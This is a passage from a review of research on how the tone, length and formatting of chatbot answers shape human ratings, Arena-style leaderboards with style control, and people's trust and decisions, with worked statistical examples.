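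Small effects take many ratings to detect. An experimenter needs about 3,400 independent ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 52.4% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 200 for a preference of 60%. For this reason, Juzek and Ward chose the most extreme abstracts to get a larger difference between the texts, and accepted less control over everything else.

They argue that because training draws on a very large number of choices, raters' slight preference for a word such as "underscore" may lead the trained model to use it far more often. Their experiment did not train a model, so it tests only whether raters have such a preference. They also can't say why raters would favour these words. The cause might be the raters' age or dialect, or the task itself, if people who skim unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality.

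### Scientific paragraphs that a model has polished

People often use language models to polish their writing, which is supposed to change the style but not the content. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked 20 researchers in language technology to compare 200 paragraphs from papers in their field with versions revised by GPT-3.5. The prompts came from a survey of colleagues and students and included "Please polish the following text". Two of the researchers compared each pair without knowing which paragraph GPT-3.5 had revised.

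The readers judged which paragraph better fitted each of eight statements, and how strongly. There were two statements for each of four qualities. The two for clarity, for example, were about reading the text smoothly and understanding it without difficulty. The averages below are on a scale from −2 to 2, with the published signs reversed so that positive numbers favour the paraphrase.

| Quality | Average preference | In standard deviations | p-value |
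|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.054 |

The paraphrases did best on clarity and fairly well on excitement, which here meant enjoying the text and wanting to read the paper. The average preference on trustworthiness was small, but some readers clearly favoured the human paragraphs while others strongly favoured the paraphrases. Readers were split in the same way on authenticity. The tests appear to treat about 400 judgements as independent although they came from only 20 people, so the true p-values are probably higher.

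In interviews afterwards, five of the readers were generally negative about machine writing, even though the ratings overall favoured the paraphrases. They had tried to guess which text involved a model, but weren't sure of their guesses.

Miletić and Falk did not check that the paraphrases kept the content, and there are signs that some did not. They note that GPT-3.5 often removed references when it improved a text, a loss of content that could affect trust. In the paper's example pair, translation systems "can naturally include numerous languages" in the rougher paragraph, evidently the original, but "now embrace multiple languages" in the smoother one, which presents a possibility as a fact.

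That original also contains awkward grammar, which the paraphrase corrects. Readers who found the paraphrase clearer were probably right, and their ratings may have had nothing to do with its tone. The excitement ratings are harder to explain by grammar alone. Readers may have liked the livelier wording, or enjoyed the text more because it was easier to read.

### Asking about content and choice together

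None of these experiments asked people both how informative each text was and which one they preferred. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studied 69 readers with machine learning experience. For each of three papers, a reader saw the authors' own abstract, a version edited by a small Llama model, and one the model had written from the full paper. Readers rated abstracts on several qualities, including comprehensiveness, and chose their favourite.

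The edited version was the favourite in 45% of cases, and each of the others in 27–28%. It was also rated best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness. The rating closest to perceived content is comprehensiveness, which was measured with statements such as the abstract "provides a clear summary of the results". Akpinar and colleagues do not highlight an advantage for the edited version on this rating, so the preference for it may be due more to readability than to an impression of extra content.

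The study can't settle this, because the editing prompt deliberately changed the content by instructing the model to include objectives, results and main conclusions and to leave out citations and future plans. Each task also focused on one of the three abstracts and used the other two for comparison, so there is no full set of ratings to compare with each choice. Half of the readers knew who or what had written each abstract. The others had to guess, and did so unreliably, but their guesses still influenced their ratings of clarity, comprehensiveness and credibility.

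No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have varied the tone of model answers while keeping their claims the same, and asked the same people how informative each answer was and which of the two they preferred. The written justifications in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* could offer a first clue. If raters who chose the flattering answer often praised its detail, that would suggest its tone had changed what they thought it contained, but the paper does not report such an analysis.

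### The experiments compared

The last column of this table shows which of the three explanations for a higher rating each experiment does not rule out: the content changed, raters perceived the content differently, or raters liked the style.

| Experiment | What varied | How researchers checked content | Size of effect | Routes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertiveness and complexity, through hidden instructions | Authors checked 300 answers for each type of error, but did not match claims | Factual error rate understated by 22.3 points in assertive answers and 5.4 in cautious ones | All three; the missed errors suggest that tone misled some raters |
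| Wu and Aji | Factual errors, length and quality of English | Authors read and edited every answer to fit its category | Crowd took off 66 points for major errors, 76 for bad grammar and 121 for brevity | Content changed by design; tone not tested |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, one at a time | Rewriting twice; no reported comparison of claims | Longer answer chosen in 33.7% of pairs, jargon in 20.9%, flattery in about 50% | All three, possibly cancelling out for flattery |
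| Juzek and Ward | Words that human feedback may promote | Same keywords and similar length; authors looked for other differences in language | 52.4% against 47.6% | All three |
| Miletić and Falk | Human paragraphs against polished versions | Authors selected usable pairs; no reported comparison of claims | 0.38 standard deviations for clarity, 0.26 for excitement and 0.10 for trustworthiness | All three; better grammar probably explains part of the gain in clarity |
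| Akpinar and colleagues | Human, edited and model-written abstracts | Same paper; editing prompt changed what to include | Edited version chosen in 45% of cases, against 33% by chance | All three, plus beliefs about who wrote the text |

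## Voting records from public comparison sites

Most experiments on model answers involved a few hundred raters or fewer, usually judging prompts that researchers had chosen. Public comparison sites have far more votes, from people asking their own questions. Arena (2026) put its total at more than five million in February. Nobody controls how the answers on these sites differ, so analysts have to use statistics afterwards to look for the influence of style. Whether style affects the scores matters to developers. In April 2025, Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

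### How votes become a ranking

A model that wins 60% of its votes against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. To allow for this, Arena uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. It gives each language model m a strength β_m and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

> P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

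A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing

> −Σ [y·log P + (1 − y)·log(1 − P)]

where the sum covers all votes, and y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won.

The curve is the same as in the Elo chess formula that Wu and Aji used, but Elo ratings change after each match, while the Bradley-Terry model fits all the votes at once. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) puts them on the chess scale. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the site has to fix one score by hand. For instance, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the score of Mixtral, an old model, at 1114.

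Close scores may differ only by chance, so several models can share a rank. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a typical rule, used on a rival site. A model's rank is one plus the number of higher-scoring models whose margins of error do not overlap with its own.

### Adding style to the same formula

In August 2024 Li and colleagues extended this model to include style. The original version of their post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), appeared on the site of the research group that started Arena. The formula for *style control* is

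> P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … )

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature of style, and each γ is a coefficient that the computer estimates along with the strengths. The first version used four features: length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For each feature f,

> z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

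followed by a rescaling. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

To see how a rank can change, suppose a site has only two models, a verbose one (V) and a terse one (T), and 1,000 votes between them. V usually writes three times as much as T, but sometimes their answers are equally long.

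| Votes | V's answer | T's answer | z for length | Votes for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 300 words | 100 words | 0.5 | 480 (60%) |
| 200 | 200 words | 200 words | 0 | 90 (45%) |
| All 1,000 | | | | 570 (57%) |

Without style control, the difference in strength, β_V − β_T, depends only on the vote totals. It is ln(570/430), or 0.28, which puts V 49 points ahead. With style control, the votes on equally long answers determine this difference, because z is zero for them. The difference is then ln(90/110), or −0.20, so the same votes now put V second instead of first, 35 points behind. The other 800 votes determine the coefficient for length, γ. V's log-odds in those votes are ln(480/320), or 0.41, so 0.41 = −0.20 + 0.5γ and γ is about 1.21.

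Style control compares votes between the same models in which the length gap between their answers varied. If V in the example always wrote exactly three times as much as T, the votes between them could not show whether people liked V's length or something else about V.

### Length and layout in 2024

LMSYS fitted the model with length, with layout and with both.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
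|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the model includes both length and layout, the coefficient for length is eight times the largest layout coefficient. The post does not define its rescaling, but it probably means dividing each feature by its standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent, and otherwise equal, wins about 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51%. These advantages equal 43 and 5 Elo points.

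Layout looks more important in the rankings than in the coefficients. This table gives some models' ranks before and after each correction.

| Model | No control | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
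| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Correcting for layout alone moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone. This is partly because long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so the layout features act as a proxy for length when length is left out. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included. A model's corrected rank also depends on how unusual its style is, so a model that uses far more bold type than its rivals can drop several places even if the coefficient for bold type is small.

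Ranks can also exaggerate the changes, because when scores are this close, a modest change in score can move a model many places. Five models in the published table tied for sixth before the correction and ranked between fourth and eighteenth after it. The post says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth in the overall ranking and rose only in the ranking for hard prompts, from fourth to third.

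### Emoji and sentiment

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added two features that are closer to tone than length and layout are. The first was the number of emoji. The second was a label from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read each conversation and classified the chatbot's tone on five levels from "very negative" to "very positive". The model was told to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was cheerful.

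Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Merely positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. These are raw results, with no allowance for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. The coefficients from the full model are much less striking:

| Feature | With length and layout | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
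| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Converting these to win rates requires knowing how the labels entered the model, which is not stated in the post. If each label counts as 1 when it applies and 0 when it does not, a very positive answer has an advantage of 0.0285 + 0.0258 = 0.0543 over a neutral one and would win 51.4% of votes between otherwise equal answers. If Chen and colleagues divided the labels by their standard deviations, as they did with length, the advantage is larger, because a rare label has a small standard deviation. For example, if 10% of answers are very positive and 50% are neutral, the predicted win rate is about 53%, still far below 64%.

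Most of the raw advantage must therefore be associated with other variables in the statistical model. Some is associated with length and layout, since including those features shrinks the gap between the very positive and neutral coefficients by more than a third. Much of the rest is probably associated with the strengths of the language models. Chen and colleagues observe that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, so voters choosing between enthusiastic and neutral answers may often have been comparing newer models with older ones.

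The small coefficients could also understate the effect of tone. If a model is warm in nearly every answer, most of the votes it gains through warmth are counted as part of its strength, just as the votes V gains through length would be if its length never varied. So 64% is probably too high an estimate of enthusiasm's effect, and 51–53% may be too low.

One odd result suggests that the labels reflect content as well as tone. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where users reward a chatbot that plays along with real insults. A chatbot that makes only a mild remark has not followed the instruction, so voters may be choosing the answer that did what they asked, whatever they think of its tone.

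When the model included all the features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. The post's text does not give the sizes of these changes.

### Long answers and slow answers on Showdown

On Scale AI's Showdown, people use an ordinary chat application in which they can switch between models. From time to time it offers them a comparison between an answer from the model they are already using and one from a different model, with both names hidden. Users can decline before seeing either answer. About 60% of users have taken part in three comparisons or fewer, and 89% are at college or hold a degree.

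When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer answer won 67% of the time and the shorter one 20%. Users could also call both answers good or both bad. If such ties made up the remaining 13%, the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that had a winner. That is a strong preference, but 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, and the shorter answer to a difficult question may have left a lot out.

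Scale AI also controlled for the amount of formatting and for how long each answer took to load. People favoured longer, more formatted and slower answers. Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of thorough work. That would resemble an effect of perceived content, but the cause would be outside the text. Scale AI also says that unmeasured differences could explain the result. For example, some models "think" before they answer, which helped on difficult prompts in Scale AI's data, so a long wait may go with a better answer.

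Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any correction and fourth with all the controls. Controlling for length alone had the same effect. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site. GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster Google model, fell from fifth to eighth.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had the opposite problem, because they did not consistently add formatting when accessed through OpenAI's API and Scale AI chose not to ask them to. Correcting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth, but applying all the controls returned it to ninth. A one-line instruction might have made these answers look much like the others, so o3's low uncorrected rank may partly reflect how the site set it up.

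### Clinicians' votes

*MedArena* had collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians by November 2025, all on answers to the clinicians' own questions. The median time per vote was 55 seconds. Ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96, and the paper concludes that differences in style do not significantly affect the rankings.

The top models can change order without much effect on that correlation, because it depends mostly on the wide gap between the best and worst models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost first place after the correction. It is third in the paper's text, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and another model, but second in the paper's table, which omits Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but stayed ninth of the ten models in the table.

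The coefficients differ considerably from Arena's. The estimate for bold text was 0.631, so an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would get about 65% of the votes. The estimate for lists was −0.399, so clinicians seemed to dislike them. These results may not reflect separate preferences. The researchers counted bold text by its double asterisks and lists partly by an asterisk followed by a space. Taken literally, the list rule would also count the end of most bold phrases. Features that overlap this much can easily receive large coefficients with opposite signs.

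Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. In the full model, however, the coefficient for length was 0.118 and not statistically significant. Its 95% interval, −0.073 to 0.322, also includes Arena's estimate of 0.249. So the votes are too few to show whether clinicians care less about length than Arena's visitors do.

*MedArena* is the only one of these sites with voters' explanations. Clinicians could explain their votes, and did so for 153 of them. About a third of the explanations concerned depth and detail, such as "Model B is a bit more detailed", and about a fifth concerned accuracy. These explanations are the closest that any of the records come to measuring perceived content. *MedArena* argues that the clinicians must have meant more than extra text, since length did not explain the votes, but the argument is weak because the interval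 for length is wide. Nobody reports counting the claims in the two answers, so the explanations cannot show whether the preferred answers contained more content.

### Nine features in three sets of votes

Few of these analyses measure tone in any detail. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, scored answers on nine features, including friendliness, authoritativeness, persuasiveness and figurative language. They used three public datasets of preferences, two of them from Arena. To reduce differences in content, they kept only open-ended English questions with one reply from each model, and only pairs of replies with similar meanings, as measured by an automatic score. That left 1,069 to 1,472 comparisons in each dataset.

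The table gives the statistically significant results, as the change in the odds of winning when a feature increases by one unit.

| Dataset | Features that raised the odds | Features that lowered them |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaPref | Information richness (89%), friendliness (29%), complex vocabulary (27%) | None |
| ChatbotArena | Information richness (68%), figurative language (58%), presentation (16%) | None |
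| MultiPref | Complex vocabulary (46%), presentation (24%), interactiveness (20%), persuasiveness (18%) | Authoritativeness (11%) |

No feature was significant in all three datasets, and friendliness was significant in only one. Chevi and colleagues conclude that different groups of users like different styles. But the models and questions also differed between datasets, which could explain the disagreement equally well. The largest effect in both Arena datasets was for information richness, which has little to do with style. If the measure works, those voters mostly preferred more informative answers.

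Unlike style control, the regression also does not account for the strength of the model that wrote each answer. If better models in ArenaPref happened to be friendlier, the estimated effect of friendliness would include the effects of their other qualities.

In a follow-up, Chevi and colleagues gave ten people in Britain three-level sliders for the nine features and let them adjust answers to three questions until they liked the result. More extroverted participants preferred less friendly and less figurative answers, while more neurotic ones preferred more figurative language. After filtering, 162 choices remained, but with ten participants, each personality trait had at most ten different values. The researchers also tested nine features against six traits, and about three of those 54 tests would be significant by chance alone. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it is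 too small to contradict the study by Okoso and colleagues, in which extroverts responded more favourably to humorous film descriptions.

### Why the coefficients are not causal effects

All these analyses find patterns in votes on answers that already differed in many ways. LMSYS acknowledges this with the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works step by step tends to write more and to be right more often. The regression attributes the benefit of both to length.

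Suppose that the log-odds of a vote for A are really

> β_A − β_B + γz + δq

where q is the difference in useful content between these two particular answers and δ is how much voters value it. If longer answers tend to be more useful, so that q is on average κz, a regression without q will estimate the coefficient for length as roughly γ + δκ. An estimate of 0.25 could mean that voters like length itself (γ = 0.25 and δκ = 0). It could equally mean that they hardly care about it and value what comes with it (γ = 0.05 and δκ = 0.20).

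In the example with V and T, style control is right to discount V's wins if its 300-word answers won because they were padded to look thorough. But if they won because they contained a second remedy that T had left out, style control penalizes V for being useful. The 1,000 votes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the correction is right.

The second explanation is probably true at least in part. Longer answers have an advantage on Arena and Showdown, but they usually lost in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where the model was told to add length and nothing else. However, the raters and questions also differed between these sources.

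Style control can also correct too little. Arena's standard features don't measure warmth, confidence or humour, so any votes a model gains from them still count towards its score. Adding a measure of tone helps only if a model's tone varies from answer to answer. A "style-controlled" score therefore doesn't isolate substance, because it still includes much of the effect of style and removes some of the effect of substance that goes with length.

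A single coefficient also averages over all voters and all kinds of questions. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches than on ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). An average near zero for emoji might combine voters who like them with voters who strongly dislike them.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version of Maverick on Arena was labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Users questioned its result. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said the model was customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, and promised to rank the version Meta had released for download and to tighten its rules.

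This experimental model fell when Chen and colleagues applied their controls, which suggests that length, layout and tone contributed to its success. How much each contributed is unknown. Tuning a model to win votes can also improve its answers in other ways, and LMArena did not say in its statement what Meta changed. The score belonged to a different model from the one that people could download.

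Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized the site more broadly. It reported that some companies could test models privately without disclosing it and publish only selected scores, and argued that unequal access to Arena's data let companies fit their models to the site. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that any company could test several versions and that the benefit was small. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes raises the score by around 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

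That calculation deals with luck. If 50 equally good versions are tested, the top one probably got there by luck, and new votes will correct its score. But if the versions differ in style and voters prefer one of them, it will keep its lead as new votes are added. LMArena says that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model. People disagree about whether a more agreeable tone counts as a substantial improvement.

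If a released model differs from the version its developer tested before release, Arena now removes it from the ranking until it can test the public version. Companies may still try several private versions, and they may tune a model for voters as long as they release the same model to everyone.

### Should a ranking remove style?

Scale AI thinks a ranking should measure what models can do, and should therefore separate style from substance. The case of o3 supports this view. Formatting is easy to change, and a business that will add its own instructions about length and layout has little reason to care about a model's defaults. Impressive presentation can also hide mistakes from voters who do not check for them.

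Arena made the opposing case in July 2026, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chatbot has to communicate well, and formatting and prose are part of that. The uncorrected ranking is also more informative for someone who will use a chatbot as it comes, because the corrected ranking describes a hypothetical model whose answers have the same length and layout as its rivals' answers.

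Different users need different rankings, which is a good argument for publishing them both with and without style control. But style control reduces the credit for a layout equally whether voters enjoy it or are misled by it.

Some corrections are less controversial than the one for length. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a new kind of comparison that interrupts ordinary chats. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when earlier answers in the chat came from the same company. Arena added both features to the regression, as it had with length. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so correcting for it cannot remove real quality, whereas correcting for length can, because length is partly a sign of content.

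Arena now also has a factuality ranking, which deals with hidden mistakes more directly. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that this ranking and style control both address the concern that people will choose a well-presented answer full of errors. AI agents extract the claims in a sample of answers and search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average estimate wins a second, artificial vote. Arena then fits one set of model strengths to both kinds of vote, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

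Across more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive relation between how much people like a model and how factual it is. Arena adds that a long answer with many facts may seem comprehensive and win a vote while introducing errors. The new score penalizes those errors without penalizing length as such, but because it is an average, it doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer about peppermint oil can omit heartburn without lowering its score, and a claim that the capsules "may reduce" pain is less likely to be marked wrong than a claim that they do.

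### Arena's current practice and the missing trials

Style control has become a standard part of the site. LMArena released the code for it in December 2025, and in April 2026 Arena was publishing rankings with and without it for text, uploaded images, web search and documents. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which collects scores from several sites, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. Search is an exception, because Arena switched its ranking to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 while it studied how style affects search answers.

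The features that style control adjusts for seem to have changed little since 2024. Chen and colleagues said in April 2025 that sentiment control would soon reach every category. But the style control data that LMArena released that July contained only counts of tokens and formatting, and the changelog does not mention sentiment or emoji between then and late October 2026. The main ranking therefore probably still does not correct for tone. The factuality ranking is also optional, so a visitor who changes no settings sees scores adjusted only for length and formatting.

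In 2024 Li and colleagues also promised randomized trials of length, layout and other features, and the copy of their post on Arena's site still listed these as future work in October 2026. Neither Arena's changelog nor its list of research posts up to November 2026 includes such a trial, so Arena has probably not run the trials, or at least has not published them. Layout would be the easiest feature to test, because the site could randomly show the same words with or without headings and bold type. To test length and tone, someone would have to rewrite the answers and then check that the claims had not changed.

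## Effects of tone on decisions and fact-checking

Arena's votes record which answer people prefer, but not whether they believe it or would act on it. Someone who votes for the warm basil answer may not change how they water the plant. Other researchers have looked at what people do after reading an AI's text, such as whether they change their opinion, accept a wrong answer or check what the AI wrote elsewhere.

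### The same advice in a second tone

*Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, by Okoso and colleagues, reports three experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch seven invented films. In the second, 338 people said how much they agreed with five disputed proposals, such as making students wear uniforms. In the third, 215 people read short profiles of ten real defendants and predicted how likely each was to reoffend within two years.

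Everyone judged the same items three times: first without any AI text, then with a neutral text, and finally with a text in an assigned tone. The text was an advertisement for the film, an argument for the proposal, or a risk score with reasons. For each person, the researchers calculated the average change between the second and third rounds:

> d = (1/n) Σ (s₃ − s₂)

Here n is the number of items, and s₂ and s₃ are the person's scores for an item in the two rounds. For the risk predictions, the researchers used the size of each change and ignored its direction.

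Scores can change between rounds even if tone has no effect, because people get bored or reconsider. One group therefore read neutral text in both rounds, and its average change measures the effect of repetition. This does not control for novelty, because the other groups could see that the wording had changed and may have reacted to the change itself as well as to the new tone. The neutral text also always came first, so the experiments do not show how people would respond to a humorous argument if they had not already read and scored a serious version.

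The last column of this table is calculated from the published F values and the numbers of participants. Chance alone would produce an average of 1–2% in that column.

| Experiment | What people rated | F | p | Variation in score changes associated with tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Wish to watch | 1.60 | 0.18 | 2.2% |
| Opinions | Agreement | 4.40 | 0.002 | 5.0% |
| Opinions | Confidence | 2.45 | 0.046 | 2.9% |
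| Opinions | Own knowledge of the topic | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.1% |
| Reoffending | Predicted risk | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.3% |
| Reoffending | Confidence | 2.52 | 0.042 | 4.6% |

The clearest effect was that humorous arguments lowered agreement compared with neutral (p=0.006), formal (p=0.007) and authoritative ones (p=0.020). Okoso and colleagues suggest that the jokes made the arguments less credible. Tone had no significant overall effect on film ratings, perhaps because even the neutral advertisements had barely changed people's scores in the second round.

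The humorous arguments may also have been weaker. In the printed example, the neutral text says that cancelling student debt can let graduates contribute more to the economy. The humorous version says only that the economy "might actually start to look like it's had its morning coffee". The authoritative version makes a stronger claim than the neutral text, saying that cancellation "will decisively reduce" financial stress rather than that it "can reduce" it, but it did not get significantly more agreement.

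The question about knowledge comes closest to measuring perceived content, since a text that seems more informative should leave readers feeling better informed. Tone had no detectable effect on the answers to this question, but people had already read the same argument once, so they had little left to learn. In written comments, one person said the formal text seemed more detailed and another found it vague.

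In the reoffending experiment, the AI's risk score was the same in both rounds, so people who simply followed it had no reason to change their predictions. Tone affected participants' confidence, although no two tones differed significantly. Some groups had only 35 to 39 people, fewer than the planned 50.

Some effects varied with the reader's age or gender. Older people responded better to formal film advertisements (r=0.31) and worse to romantic ones (r=−0.31). Older participants in the 2024 study had also liked romantic product descriptions less. The effect of tone differed between men and women for films (p=0.047) and for predicted risk (p=0.013), but follow-up tests did not identify which tones were responsible. Extroversion made no significant difference, although it had in the 2024 film ratings. The researchers tested seven characteristics against six measures, so one or two of these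 results could easily be due to chance.

### Agreeing with a warm chatbot that is wrong

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people each answer six factual multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot gave wrong answers to three of the questions. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants. To check an answer, people could question the chatbot further, search the web or ask another AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

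The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words, and the researchers gave each rewritten answer the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer. They don't report comparing the claims in the two versions, but both versions recommended the same option. The opening and closing probably made the warm answers longer.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (an increase of 0.72 on the log-odds scale, p=0.030). Someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.1 to 3.9.

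The estimated effect of warmth was almost the same for correct answers (0.66, p=0.057) as for wrong ones, although Yazan and colleagues emphasize that it was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth may therefore make people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right. For all answers together, the estimate was 0.47 and not significant (p=0.077), so the evidence for any effect of warmth is weaker than it appears from the wrong answers alone.

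When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct choices (p=0.35). This is compatible with warmth increasing agreement with the chatbot, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one.

The statistical model also adjusts for people's trust in chatbots, which the researchers measured after the task. They meant to measure people's general attitude, but answering six questions with a warm chatbot could have changed it. If warmth works partly by increasing trust, the adjustment removes part of the effect, which is the mistake Fong and Grimmer warn about. The same problem applies to people's estimates of how hard each question was for the chatbot, which they gave after answering. A plain comparison of the two randomly assigned groups would avoid this problem, but the paper does not give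 one.

The researchers found no significant direct effect of warmth on checking, whether people sent the chatbot a message (p=0.39), consulted another AI source (p=0.75) or opened an ordinary website (p=0.50). These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. At the ends of the 95% interval for ordinary websites, warmth would cut the odds of opening one to a tenth or triple them.

Personal habit mattered far more than tone. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open websites. Checking did not guarantee a correct answer, because some questions had conflicting answers online. Yazan and colleagues think warmth sways people when they are unsure which source to believe.

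They also think it does so subconsciously, because only seven people mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven saw it as a negative. But when asked directly about warmth, people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one 4.78. Many may have noticed the friendliness without thinking it affected their choice, or without wanting to admit that it did.

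The sample probably underrepresents people who rely heavily on chatbots. Many people left the study when they learned they had to install the browser extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who accepted all six answers and finished in under five minutes. Some of them may have been careless, but others may use chatbots that way.

### Longer explanations and confidence in an answer

A person can choose a chatbot's answer without being sure of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured belief directly by asking 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. In the experiments that varied the wording, 179 of them each judged 40 answers. The researchers kept the model's answer to each question the same and had the model explain it at different lengths and with different degrees of certainty. Long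 explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest kind gave no reasons and had a median of 9 words.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data are 25 times as probable if length affects confidence as if it does not. Short explanations produced more confidence than no explanation (Bayes factor above 100).

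Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, people were more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, while guessing would give 50%. The answers were the same at every explanation length, so the extra confidence was unjustified.

Length is different from tone, and the long explanations also contained more reasons. Readers who thought a long explanation gave more support for the answer were often right about the text, but they were mistaken if they took this as a sign that the answer was correct.

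How certain an answer sounded had an even clearer effect. People were most confident after "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". As with the confident peppermint answer, this is mostly an effect of content. The instructions to sound more or less certain sometimes changed more than the stated certainty. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about the correct answer to a physics question, one of its short explanations ended by recommending a different option.

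A further experiment with 81 people kept the content more constant by having the models rewrite one explanation to sound more or less sure. In the printed example, the wording of the physics barely changes. The results were similar, so they do not seem to depend on the models giving different reasons.

The multiple-choice experiments also show that beliefs can change without decisions improving. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at explanations whose wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. Between a correct and an incorrect GPT-3.5 answer, people had more confidence in the correct one 69% of the time with these explanations, compared with 59% with ordinary ones. Their own choices were no more accurate, because they seldom knew a better answer even when they had good reason to doubt the model's.

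### A friendly guide and a curt one

Tone can also affect how well people carry out a task. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with directions from a chatbot. Among users of the friendly version, 76% found the right building, compared with 62% of those using the direct version (odds ratio 1.9, 95% interval 1.2 to 3.1). Users of the friendly version were also more satisfied with the conversation, giving it an average score of 101.9, compared with 95.9 for the direct version, on a scale from 19 to 133.

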